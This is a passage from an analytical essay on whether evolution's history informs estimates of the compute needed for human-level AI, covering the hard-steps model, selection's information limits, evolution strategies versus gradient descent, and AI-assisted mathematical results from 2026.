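Mills and colleagues consider the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals and humans. People have thought each very improbable mainly because it seems to have happened only once. But a change might appear only once for other reasons. The first species to make it may have filled the niche and kept out latecomers, or altered the planet so that nothing could repeat it. Other lineages may have made the same change and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils.

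For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, in the ancestor of algae and plants. Then they realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of this second case.

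If evolution had to wait for oxygen, humans also look less late. They appeared about 400 million years into a window that might last 1.4 billion years, less than a third of the way through. By the dart calculation, the chance of completing three hard steps that early in the window would be only 2%.

In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that each delay could have an environmental cause, but says that Mills and colleagues leave two facts unexplained. The candidate steps are roughly evenly spaced, and the typical gap is about as long as the time Earth has left. Without hard steps, he thinks, this would be "a remarkable coincidence". He adds that we see no civilisations spreading across the sky, so something must make them extremely rare. If nothing in our past was improbable, an enormous barrier must still lie ahead.

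The even spacing is weaker support than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues put the average gap at 0.84 billion years, close to the 0.9 billion that the model predicts for five steps. But steps that occur at random times are rarely evenly spaced. If five were scattered over 5.5 billion years, the shortest gap would average about 0.15 billion years and the longest about 2.2 billion. The actual shortest gap is 0.5 or 0.6 billion years and the longest is between 1.1 and 1.4 billion, which is more regular than the model predicts. Some researchers also used even spacing as a test when choosing candidate steps, which may explain part of the pattern. The match with Earth's remaining time is harder to dismiss, but it is a single number, known at best to within about a factor of two.

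Hanson's better argument is that we see no sign of other civilizations in the sky. This suggests that they are rare, but evolution doesn't have to be the reason. Mills and colleagues accept that a planet's size, chemistry or orbit might determine from the start whether oxygen ever builds up. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. One way to test the model is to look for signs of life in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Those signs should be rare if the origin of life was a hard step.

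### Could the last few million years have been the hard part?

For AI, it matters most whether any of the luck came late, when brains were growing. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one has only just happened. The other six would be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of those six fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8%, and the chance for the 55 to 85 million years since the first primates is about 7 to 11%. This is why Shulman thinks it unlikely that there has been more than one hard step since primates appeared.

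That still leaves room for one hard step, which could be human intelligence itself. Ege Erdil, who asked about this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, argues that the change from apes to humans was too fast to be a hard step. If it had been one, it would typically have taken hundreds of millions of years. The chance of it happening within 6 million years, with over a billion still available, would be roughly 1 in 200.

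This seems right if the wait began with apes. But perhaps a monkey or a crow was already clever enough to be the starting point, and the crucial change could have happened in any of many lineages over a much longer time. That would make a hard step plausible again. Shulman still considers this possible, and evidence from convergent evolution can't rule it out because no other lineage reached our level.

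### How much to add to the evolution estimate

An estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI, if based on how much computation evolution did, should allow for the chance that Earth was lucky. The simplest correction is to divide the estimate by the probability that evolution produces human-level intelligence on a planet. If it does so on one planet in a million, being fairly sure of a result would take a million times as much compute. If Hard Intelligence is true, the correction is so large that the estimate becomes useless.

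The researcher John Schulman objected that this overstates the correction. Running a million separate searches and keeping the best result is much less effective than running one search a million times longer, because a long search can build on what it has already found. Erdil calculated the effect using the hard-steps model. If success requires *N* hard steps, its probability grows as *T*ᴺ, where *T* is the search time, so with ten steps, doubling the time makes success about 1,000 times as likely.

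He then needed to estimate how lucky Earth was. Hanson's model of expanding civilisations implies at least one such civilisation per cube of space a billion light years on a side, which contains about 10^20 planets. Each planet therefore has a chance of about 10^−20 of producing one over ten billion years. Raising that chance to roughly even odds requires running the search 10^(20/*N*) times longer. The table applies his formula to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

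| Hard steps | Extra search needed | Corrected estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 million times | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

Erdil used ten steps, which makes the correction small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed his argument, report a range from no correction to six orders of magnitude, which puts the estimate between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. No correction is needed if everything that matters for general intelligence evolved in roughly the last ten million years, too quickly to include a hard step.

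The formula works only if the steps were about equally hard, and the dates can't show whether they were. Two steps that each had odds of 1 in 10^10 would require a search 10^10 times longer. If the odds were instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 10^18, the combined odds would be the same, but the search would need to be 10^18 times longer. Six orders of magnitude is therefore not a safe maximum. On the other hand, 10^−20 is the chance of producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If many intelligent species never do that, the odds of producing intelligence were better than Erdil assumed.

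### Which steps an engineer can skip

Engineers don't have to repeat evolution from the beginning, though all of these corrections treat them as if they did. They don't need to create life, invent photosynthesis, assemble a complex cell or get cells to cooperate in a body, because computers already do the work for which animals needed all that. These are four of the five candidates that Mills and colleagues list. If Earth was lucky in any of them, or in its orbit or geology, that luck has no bearing on AI. Erdil likewise points out that AI researchers already have the equivalent of the origin of life.

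That leaves nervous systems and whatever separates humans from other clever animals. Real neurons might contain some subtle trick that was very hard to evolve and that engineers have missed. Shulman and Bostrom raised this possibility in 2012, but it is harder to believe now that networks of much simpler artificial neurons have produced new mathematical proofs. Engineers can also study animal brains, so they could copy even an improbable design.

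A lucky plan for the brain would be harder to detect. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most kinds can never develop into a human-level brain. Whichever kind appears first spreads and leaves no room for a better one, so most planets soon get stuck. On the few that start with the right kind, the later steps are easy, clever animals evolve in several branches, and the timing of these steps looks just like Earth's. Shulman and Bostrom concede that neither convergence nor timing could reveal this kind of luck. They add that AI researchers might reach a similar dead end, but unlike evolution, they can notice that a design has stopped improving and start again with another.

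## Engineered search compared with natural selection

Natural selection can't start again with a new design, and it gets very little information from each attempt. Genes vary at random, and all that counts is how many descendants an animal leaves over its whole life. MacKay (2002), in a draft textbook on information theory, describes natural selection as a teacher that gives each individual only a few bits of feedback. An animal with a defective protein might have two grandchildren instead of four, but that number doesn't identify the defect.

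### How much selection can add in a generation

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If each pair of parents has four offspring and two survive to breed, selection keeps half of the candidates, which amounts to one bit. If they have 16 and two survive, selection keeps an eighth, which amounts to three bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this reasoning in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* to argue for a strict limit on evolution, but he later added that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match his result.

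David MacKay asked how much information selection could have added to the human line since it split from other apes. He assumed 400,000 generations, or 4 million years at ten years each. If a billion individuals each received two bits per generation, the total would be 8 × 10^14 bits, but nearly all of this is repetition. In a population twice as large, selection mostly corrects the same defects twice as often. The biologist John Maynard Smith therefore suggested that a species gains about one bit per generation, whatever its size.

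MacKay thought this might be far too low for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives.

If offspring differ from their parents only by mutation, progress is slow, because random changes to a fairly good genome usually make it worse. With sex, each child gets a random mixture of its parents' bits. The children are as fit as their parents on average, but some get more than their share of good bits. For a genome of G bits, the spread in fitness is around √G, so keeping the fitter half raises the average by an amount of that order. With a genome of 10,000 bits, three quarters of them good, average fitness in the model rises by about half a bit per generation with mutation alone and by roughly 30 bits with sex.

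| Gain per generation | Total over 400,000 generations | As a computer file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 4 × 10^5 bits | 50 kilobytes |
| 100 bits (√G for G = 10^4) | 4 × 10^7 bits | 5 megabytes |
| 10,000 bits (√G for G = 10^8) | 4 × 10^9 bits | 500 megabytes |

Robert Worden, who derived a limit of about one bit per generation in 1995, rejects the faster rates. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) argues that fitness is more like a product, in which a single zero makes the total zero, than a sum. How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails.

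That objection only partly succeeds. MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank the offspring, and multiplying positive factors gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. But the model does mostly leave out interactions in which a gene helps in some genetic backgrounds and harms in others, and these are common in real organisms.

A more general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how much selection narrows the range of likely outcomes, compared with mutation and chance alone. They then prove that the gain in one generation is at most:

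k × N × C, where C = Σ x × w × log₂ w, summed over all genotypes

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. For each genotype, x is its share of the population and w is its fitness relative to the average. If half the population has all the offspring, w is 2 for that half and 0 for the rest, so C is one bit. The limit for 10,000 sexually reproducing animals is then 20,000 bits per generation.

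The limit can be this high because selection can act weakly on thousands of genes at once, making the good version of each slightly more common. Stronger selection on a single gene is much less efficient. Worden's limit was stricter because his model left out chance. The limit from Hledík and colleagues is a maximum, and a real species may gain far less.

The difference affects estimates of how much new brain design separates people from apes. Under Worden's limit, the brain's design gained less than one bit per generation, or under 13 kilobytes over the past two million years at 20 years per generation. Nearly all of the human brain's design would then already have been in other mammals. At MacKay's highest rate, the human additions could be as large as a major piece of software.

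### The genome as a cap on inherited design

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, roughly 700 megabytes. Spread over the brain's 10^14 or more synapses, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit each. Genes therefore can't specify each connection individually. They have to encode rules for how the brain grows and learns, and experience determines much of the remaining detail.

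Most of the genome may have nothing to do with the design. Peck and Waxman (2025) report in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that at least 7% of the genome is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness. Seven percent of the genome's 700 megabytes is 49 megabytes, about as much text as 80 books, and only part of that concerns the brain.

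Peck and Waxman call this a naive estimate and explain why counting such sites is unreliable. They use a standard model in which the effect of every site depends on every other site. A population that starts from a random genome with 5 million sites gets stuck after about 17 improvements, because any further single change would reduce fitness. All 5 million sites are now under purifying selection, so the count gives 10 million bits. But selection has altered only about one site in 300,000, and the rest of the sequence is still random. Real genomes lie between this extreme and the case where sites don't interact at all, so 49 megabytes could be a large overestimate of the information selection has put into those sites. But weak selection on other parts of the genome could add information that the count leaves out.

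A limit on the size of a design helps engineers by ruling out the possibility that a brain's learning rules need trillions of separately chosen details, but it doesn't make the rules easy to find. Nobody can guess a 256-bit encryption key, even though it is about 1.5 million times smaller than 49 megabytes.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

Computer scientists have also compared selection with learning in general. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asks which mechanisms selection can produce in a reasonable number of generations without improbable luck. An organism has to respond to conditions x, such as the levels of various proteins in a cell. The best response is f(x), its actual response is r(x), and both are either +1 or −1. Its performance is:

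Perf(r) = Σ f(x) × r(x) × D(x), summed over all conditions

D(x) is how often condition x occurs. Performance is 1 if the organism always responds correctly, −1 if it never does, and 0 if it does no better than chance. In each generation, a limited number of mutants each face a limited number of conditions. If any mutant is clearly better than the current design, one such mutant replaces it. Otherwise, a roughly equal one does. A class of targets is "evolvable" if this process gets close to any target in the class, from any starting point, with population sizes and numbers of generations that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

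Natural selection can find some targets easily. Suppose there are 100 possible conditions, each present half the time, and an organism should act only when conditions 1 and 4 both hold. A mutation can add a condition to the organism's rule, remove one, or swap one for another. That makes about 10,000 possible mutants, few enough for a population to try them all, and selection can reach the correct rule through a series of small improvements.

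For other targets, a partly correct rule scores no better than chance. Imagine a lamp with 100 switches, of which only some are connected, and which lights up when an odd number of the connected switches are on. A rule that is wrong about even one switch agrees with the lamp exactly half the time, as does a rule that is wrong about 50. Selection therefore can't improve a rule step by step and would have to search about 10^30 possible sets of switches. But someone who can record which switches are on and whether the lamp is lit needs only a little over 100 such records, because each one gives an equation and ordinary algebra can solve the equations together. Leslie Valiant proved that selection can't efficiently evolve functions of this type, known as parity functions.

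Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of targets is evolvable in this model exactly when an algorithm can learn it from correlational queries, according to Feldman and Valiant's *The Learning Power of Evolution*. Such an algorithm can propose any rule and find out how well it agrees with the target on average, but it cannot examine individual examples. One half of the proof is immediate because comparing the fitness of mutants amounts to asking such queries, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) notes. The harder half turns any algorithm that uses these queries into a process of mutation and selection. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) shows that the equivalence also holds when the target changes slowly.

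In this model, a learning algorithm can do any form of search that evolution can. Any special creative power of natural selection would have to come from something outside the model. The theorem is less helpful on how much faster engineers could be, partly because a polynomial number of generations could be a thousand or 10^30. Being able to examine examples makes a huge difference for the lamp, but Feldman and Valiant point out that when the distribution of conditions is fixed, every class known to be learnable from more general statistical questions is also evolvable. Today's training methods are also bad at large parity problems, since they average over many examples and the average contains almost no information about the answer.

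The theorem also doesn't explain where the targets come from. Valiant suggests that complex organisms evolved through a long series of stages, in which each stage's target was within reach only because of a "serendipitous" combination of the environment and what had evolved before. A learning algorithm can match evolution at each stage, but someone still has to supply the series of targets.

### Gradient descent and evolution strategies

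Engineers train neural networks mainly by gradient descent. After the network makes a prediction, a procedure called backpropagation works back through the calculation to find, for every parameter at once, how the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The prediction and backpropagation together take about three times as much computation as the prediction alone. The training program then adjusts all the parameters together.

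Evolution strategies are the closest common alternative to natural selection. They make n copies of the network, add small random changes to all the parameters of each copy, and score the copies. The network then moves in the average direction of the changes, with better-scoring changes counting for more:

step ∝ Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) × εᵢ, summed over the n copies

Here θ is the list of parameters, εᵢ is the random change to copy i, σ is the size of the changes and F is the score. Nobody needs to know how the network works internally, just as natural selection doesn't depend on anyone knowing how a gene affects an animal.

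This method gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Each copy provides one number, which reflects the slope in one random direction. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. With n copies and small changes, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true gradient is about √(n/(n + d)). If all directions matter equally, one step makes about n/(n + d) as much progress as a step along the true gradient. A model with a billion parameters would then need a billion copies to make half as much progress per step as backpropagation makes with one.

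MacKay's model of the genome is a good test case because fitness in it is a simple sum over the bits. For a genome of 10^8 bits, half of them good at the start, his formulas imply that making every bit good takes about 10^8 generations with mutation alone and tens of thousands with sex. A gradient would show which way to change every bit, so a single step could make them all good. But no biological process can calculate how an animal's number of grandchildren depends on each letter of its DNA.

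The measured gap depends heavily on the task. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested evolution strategies on Atari games and simulated robots. On most of the games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match a standard reinforcement learning method, but each unit of data took about a third of the computation. Evolution strategies also trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes, using more than a thousand processor cores at once. But OpenAI's researchers found them up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at learning to recognise handwritten digits.

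The likely reason is that a game gives only a score, so a gradient-based method also has to estimate which of its many moves deserve credit, and those estimates are noisy. With labelled digits, every example comes with the right answer, which backpropagation can use to correct every parameter.

In 2025, researchers showed that evolution strategies can work on much larger models than most people had expected. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Xin Qiu and colleagues adjusted every parameter in language models of up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 modified copies per step, and did better than reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. By the formula above, 30 copies should be far too few. The best explanation is that the models had already learned most of what they needed from gradient descent on text, so only a few directions still mattered. Salimans and colleagues had also argued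 that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters. Later that year, in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for the random changes. This let them use populations in the hundreds of thousands and train a small language model from scratch without backpropagation.

These results narrow the gap between blind variation and gradient descent for improving a model that is already good. They don't show that blind variation could replace gradient descent for the main part of training, where having the right answer for each example helps most.

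### Text as a shortcut

Text gives a language model an enormous amount of feedback, because the model learns by predicting each next token and the text contains the right answer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Each was one of roughly 50,000 possibilities, so it provided up to 16 bits of information. The total is up to nearly 5 × 10^12 bits, about a thousand times MacKay's highest estimate of the information that selection added to the human lineage in 4 million years. Much of this text is predictable or trivial, so the useful amount is much lower, but evolution had no comparable source of feedback.

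The text also contains the results of other searches. People took thousands of years to work out arithmetic, anatomy and how to write a contract, and a model can learn about all of them without repeating the work. This is a large part of why AI developers have needed far less computation than evolution used.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi, the researcher Abram Demski concedes that copying people also has a limit, because a model that only imitates human text can't be expected to do better than the people who wrote it. Demski describes two ways in which developers have raised this limit. They first trained models on people's judgements of which answers were better, and people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Developers then turned to problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.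 A model tries many chains of reasoning, and training reinforces those that reach correct answers. No person has to know the answer or be able to judge it, so the limit depends on which answers can be checked reliably.

Engineers can also copy from brains. The convolutional networks that first made computers good at recognising photographs took their basic layout from experiments on the visual cortex of cats. So far, however, engineers have got only a few general ideas from brains, and no detailed design. Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that there are dozens of theories about what the layers of the human cortex do, all incompatible with one another.

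### Variation that is no longer blind

Gradient descent can't search for everything, because it needs a score that changes smoothly with the parameters. It can't search for computer programs, for example, because a small change to a program usually breaks it, as Yampolskiy noted.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random mutation with a language model:

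1. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically.
2. The language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes.
3. A computer runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best and most varied ones go into a database, from which the next round starts.

AlphaEvolve's language model was trained on a great deal of code, so its changes usually make sense, and it can coordinate changes across many lines. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, and it sped up part of the training of its own underlying models. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and beat it in about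 a fifth.

Even without a theory to explain it, this is good evidence that informed variation works better than blind variation for writing programs. But someone had to choose each problem and write the scoring rule. There is no quick, automatic way to score whether a design would grow into a general intelligence, and a slow or misleading score would remove much of the advantage. A later section covers how much AI can speed up AI research itself.

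### What evolution had that engineers lack

Faster search helps only if engineers are searching in the right place, and Tsvi doubts that they are. He thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long search that varied many aspects of the design at once. That search tested each design by how well it could grow into a capable mind over a lifetime of seeing, moving and thinking. He says people have few such ideas, and the ones they have "aren't that impressive".

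This is consistent with MacKay's point about feedback. An animal's life yields only a few bits, but everything that happened to the animal contributed to them. An engineer's test yields far more bits, though about a much narrower question.

Natural evolution is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and more complex forms. Attempts to imitate it on computers tend to settle on one solution and stop, and nobody knows which features of nature make the difference. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, report on a workshop where biologists and computer scientists discussed why artificial evolution falls so far short of natural evolution.

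Ken Stanley built a simulation in which mazes evolved along with the agents that solved them. An agent could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if an agent solved it. Only a limited number of agents could reproduce by solving any one maze, so they couldn't all rely on the easiest one. The mazes and agents became steadily more complex and varied, but the mazes never became another kind of environment. Stanley considered the lack of rich simulated environments a major limitation. Building richer ones takes computation, which is also what makes estimates of evolution's search so uncertain.

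*Evolution and the structure of learning agents* (Raj, 2012) estimates how long it could take to find improvements without any idea of where to look. Alok Raj supposes that every improvement requires R bits to change together, so blind search has to try 2^R combinations for each one. With R = 30, a billion agents at a time and 400 million bits to find, evolving something that learns as well as a 25-year-old human would take 170 million years. Raj's principles are hypotheses, and he chose R = 30 for convenience. The formula also assumes that the search has no guidance about which combinations to try, and engineers are best placed to provide that guidance.

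Part of Tsvi's evidence that engineers lack these ideas is now out of date. He pointed to language models' poor performance on truly novel and creative tasks, and Demski agreed about the models of the time. Since then, an AI system has found the core of a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis without human help. Tsvi could reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that forming new concepts from raw experience, as children do, is a different ability. Both points may be right, but they support a much narrower claim than the claim that AI systems can't be creative.

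Demski's main answer is that even if intelligence depends on many separate tricks, developers can find what their systems are bad at, fix it, and look for the next weakness. A failed attempt takes some time and money, but they can try again as often as they like. This works well if each missing idea shows up as a weakness that someone can fix separately, but much less well if several ideas have to be in place before any of them helps, as with Raj's 30 bits.

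### The case for a simple core

Byrnes thinks that intelligence needs far fewer ideas. He argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers haven't found yet, and gives several reasons:

- The cortex is roughly uniform, with about 100 million repeating units that start out with random connections and learn from experience.
- The whole design of the brain has to fit into a fairly small genome.
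- Little evolution took place between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us.
- The same brain design has since produced farming, science and spacecraft, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

He concludes that the right learning algorithm could be both trained to human level and run on a single gaming graphics card. Once an early version does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research. He doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, because they lack this algorithm and make up for it with huge amounts of computation and engineering.

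The genome's small size is weaker evidence for a simple core than it first appears. Forty-nine megabytes is small next to a modern language model, but as computer code it would be about a million lines, which is plenty of room for the long list of ideas Tsvi has in mind. The short time since humans and chimpanzees split is better evidence, but only about the most recent part of human evolution. If Worden's limit is right, the human additions were tiny and most of the design is much older. That older design could have a simple core, or a complicated one that mammals had already evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

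The argument from farming and spacecraft is the most convincing, because it shows that one brain design can learn things evolution never selected for. But people with essentially modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and no single brain invented spacecraft, since each later invention built on what earlier generations had passed on. Some of the ability that Byrnes attributes to the cortex therefore comes from culture, and language models learn a good part of that culture from text.

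Byrnes distinguishes between how simple an idea is and how easy it is to find. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had proved despite a million-dollar prize, but whose proof might still turn out to be elegant. A proof found with the help of AI appeared in November 2026, more than 160 years after the hypothesis was posed. If intelligence has a simple core, research after its discovery could be very quick. But neuroscientists and AI researchers have already spent decades looking for it, and we can't infer from its simplicity how much longer they will need.

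## How far above evolved brains machines could go

Evolution has produced nothing more intelligent than people, so the case for superintelligence needs other support. Some of that support comes from asking what stopped brains from improving further and whether the same limits would apply to machines. The rest comes from comparing today's machines with people.

### What held brains back

Pregnancy and childbirth limit the size of a human baby's brain, but not the size of a computer. A newborn's head barely fits through its mother's pelvis, and biologists disagree about whether the birth canal or the energy a pregnant woman can supply is the tighter limit. An adult brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, and our ancestors had to get that energy from food.

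Neurons are also slow. Most can fire no more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. A signal that travels along a nerve fibre at 10 metres per second takes about 15 milliseconds to cross the brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels 3,000 kilometres, so two parts of a machine could be as far apart as Madrid and Helsinki and still communicate as quickly as opposite sides of a brain.

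The most important limit on evolved brains is probably that nobody can copy them. Every surgeon has to train from the beginning, and what one person learns reaches others mainly through language. In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that speech carries about 39 bits per second across a wide range of languages. At that rate, reciting the 10^15 bytes that Sharma estimates a brain can store would take about 6.5 million years. One 400-gigabit network link could transfer them in less than six hours.

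Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve. The table pairs each with the corresponding human limit.

| Limit on people | Digital advantage |
|---|---|
| They read and speak slowly | Language models can take in several books in seconds |
| Their neurons can't run faster | More or better chips speed up thinking |
| They can hold only a few things in mind at once | Working memory can be far larger, and models have already memorised large parts of the internet |
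| Each mind depends on one body | A program can move to a better computer |
| Their skills die with them | Exact copies keep everything the original learned |
| They share experience through words | Copies can share raw recordings, or the changes that learning made to their parameters |

Sharing experience is harder than the last row suggests. A recording of another system's actions doesn't show what would have happened if it had acted differently, so it may not be enough to learn from. Genewein and colleagues also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication has been good for us. People can pass on so little that they have to compress what they know into general ideas, and a machine that can share much more might never need to. Models trained on human text do seem to pick up many of our general ideas, though it is unclear whether this fully solves the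 problem.

Removing a limit makes a system more intelligent only if that limit was holding it back. Elephants have brains about three times as heavy as ours but aren't more intelligent than we are. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the highest possible intelligence were that of a brain small enough to fit through a human pelvis and able to run on the food available in Africa 200,000 years ago. People also differ enormously in mathematical ability, although their brains are similar in size and work in much the same way.

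### How many copies, and how fast

For a fixed amount of compute, an operator can run many copies slowly or a few copies quickly:

copies × speed = total FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s for one copy at human speed

The gigawatt data centre described earlier provides 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, the choices include these:

| Speed relative to a person | Copies | Thinking time per copy in one year |
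|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770,000 | 1 year |
| 10 | 77,000 | 10 years |
| 100 | 7,700 | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 77 | 10,000 years |

Every row adds up to 770,000 years of thinking per calendar year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year and a machine can run for 8,760, so this matches the working hours of about 3.4 million employees.

All of these numbers assume software as efficient as the brain. If a copy needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the numbers shrink by a factor of 100. The last row may be unreachable. If a second of human thought involves 100 steps that have to happen in order, then at 10,000 times human speed each step has to finish in a microsecond. Light in a fibre travels only 200 metres in that time, less than the length of a large data centre.

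Whether speed or more copies helps most depends on the work. A long proof gains most from speed because each step depends on the one before, while screening thousands of possible drugs gains most from copies. Neither makes each copy better at thinking, as Genewein and colleagues point out, although a very large organisation of copies might still achieve far more than one could. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them checking each other's work would be less reliable than a million different people of the same ability.

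The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a given AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. If that continued for six years, the money that now pays for 770,000 copies would pay for about three billion.

### Three mathematical results from 2026

So far, the best evidence that machines can do intellectual work beyond what people have managed comes from mathematics.

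The open question about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid motion was whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether some quantity, such as the speed, can grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that this "blowup" can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid, which the official wording of the problem allows. Its AI needed 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the equations stop describing the fluid correctly at a blowup, but proving that one can happen doesn't improve weather forecasts.

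Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, so they hope to learn more from the method than from the answer.

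The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written programs had accepted every step. One of those programs took less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

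Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found the proof together. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. He says he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked on a simpler problem, and found the right setting for trying them on the real one. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes, with dozens of suggestions that astonished him. The proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together on a problem that no unaided expert had solved in 167 years, but not that Claude would have succeeded alone. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, though it found a new related result. A week before the proof was announced, forecasters expected one in about 2035.

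The third result concerns multiplying two matrices, here tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to fall eventually to 2. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). For n = 10,000, going from 2.37 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations by a factor of about three, ignoring constant multipliers, which made the previous record methods too slow to use. The result settles a famous question, but it won't necessarily make computers faster.

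A machine that reliably finds correct answers nobody else can find has gone beyond people in that respect, whether or not it explains them well. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, deny that results like these are great achievements. They argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that these don't. They have a point about the Riemann proof in its present form, which fills more than 250,000 pages when written out, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Reading it at one page every two minutes would take more than four working years. But AI proofs don't have to stay obscure. Human experts had already unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)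 reports.

People also disagree about what these results imply outside mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because there is no quick way to test whether a wedding is well planned.

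### Proving theorems and asking questions

Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, as the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* in August 2026, shortly before the Navier-Stokes proof. He wrote that there are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page than particles in the observable universe. A machine that could settle each in a microsecond would still be working through uninteresting ones when the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find the interesting questions while looking at only a tiny fraction of the rest.

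Ord measures how much of the work in mathematics is asking the right question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, asking whether it is true supplies 199 of them and the answer supplies the last. He values new fields of mathematics even more. Someone could have explained the main ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Ord saw very little evidence that AI systems could pose such questions or invent such fields, but he thought they might learn to very quickly.

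Patel replies that AI solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics without these abilities, so it can make a lot of progress before it needs them. That seems right, but a superintelligence would also have to outperform experts at choosing what to work on.

The Riemann proof weakens Ord's argument a little. A proof that long depends on a huge number of intermediate statements, and someone has to pick each of them out of the same endless supply of useless ones. Claude evidently helped do this well. But it had a goal, and could tell whether a statement brought the proof closer. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a new field of mathematics is worth inventing.

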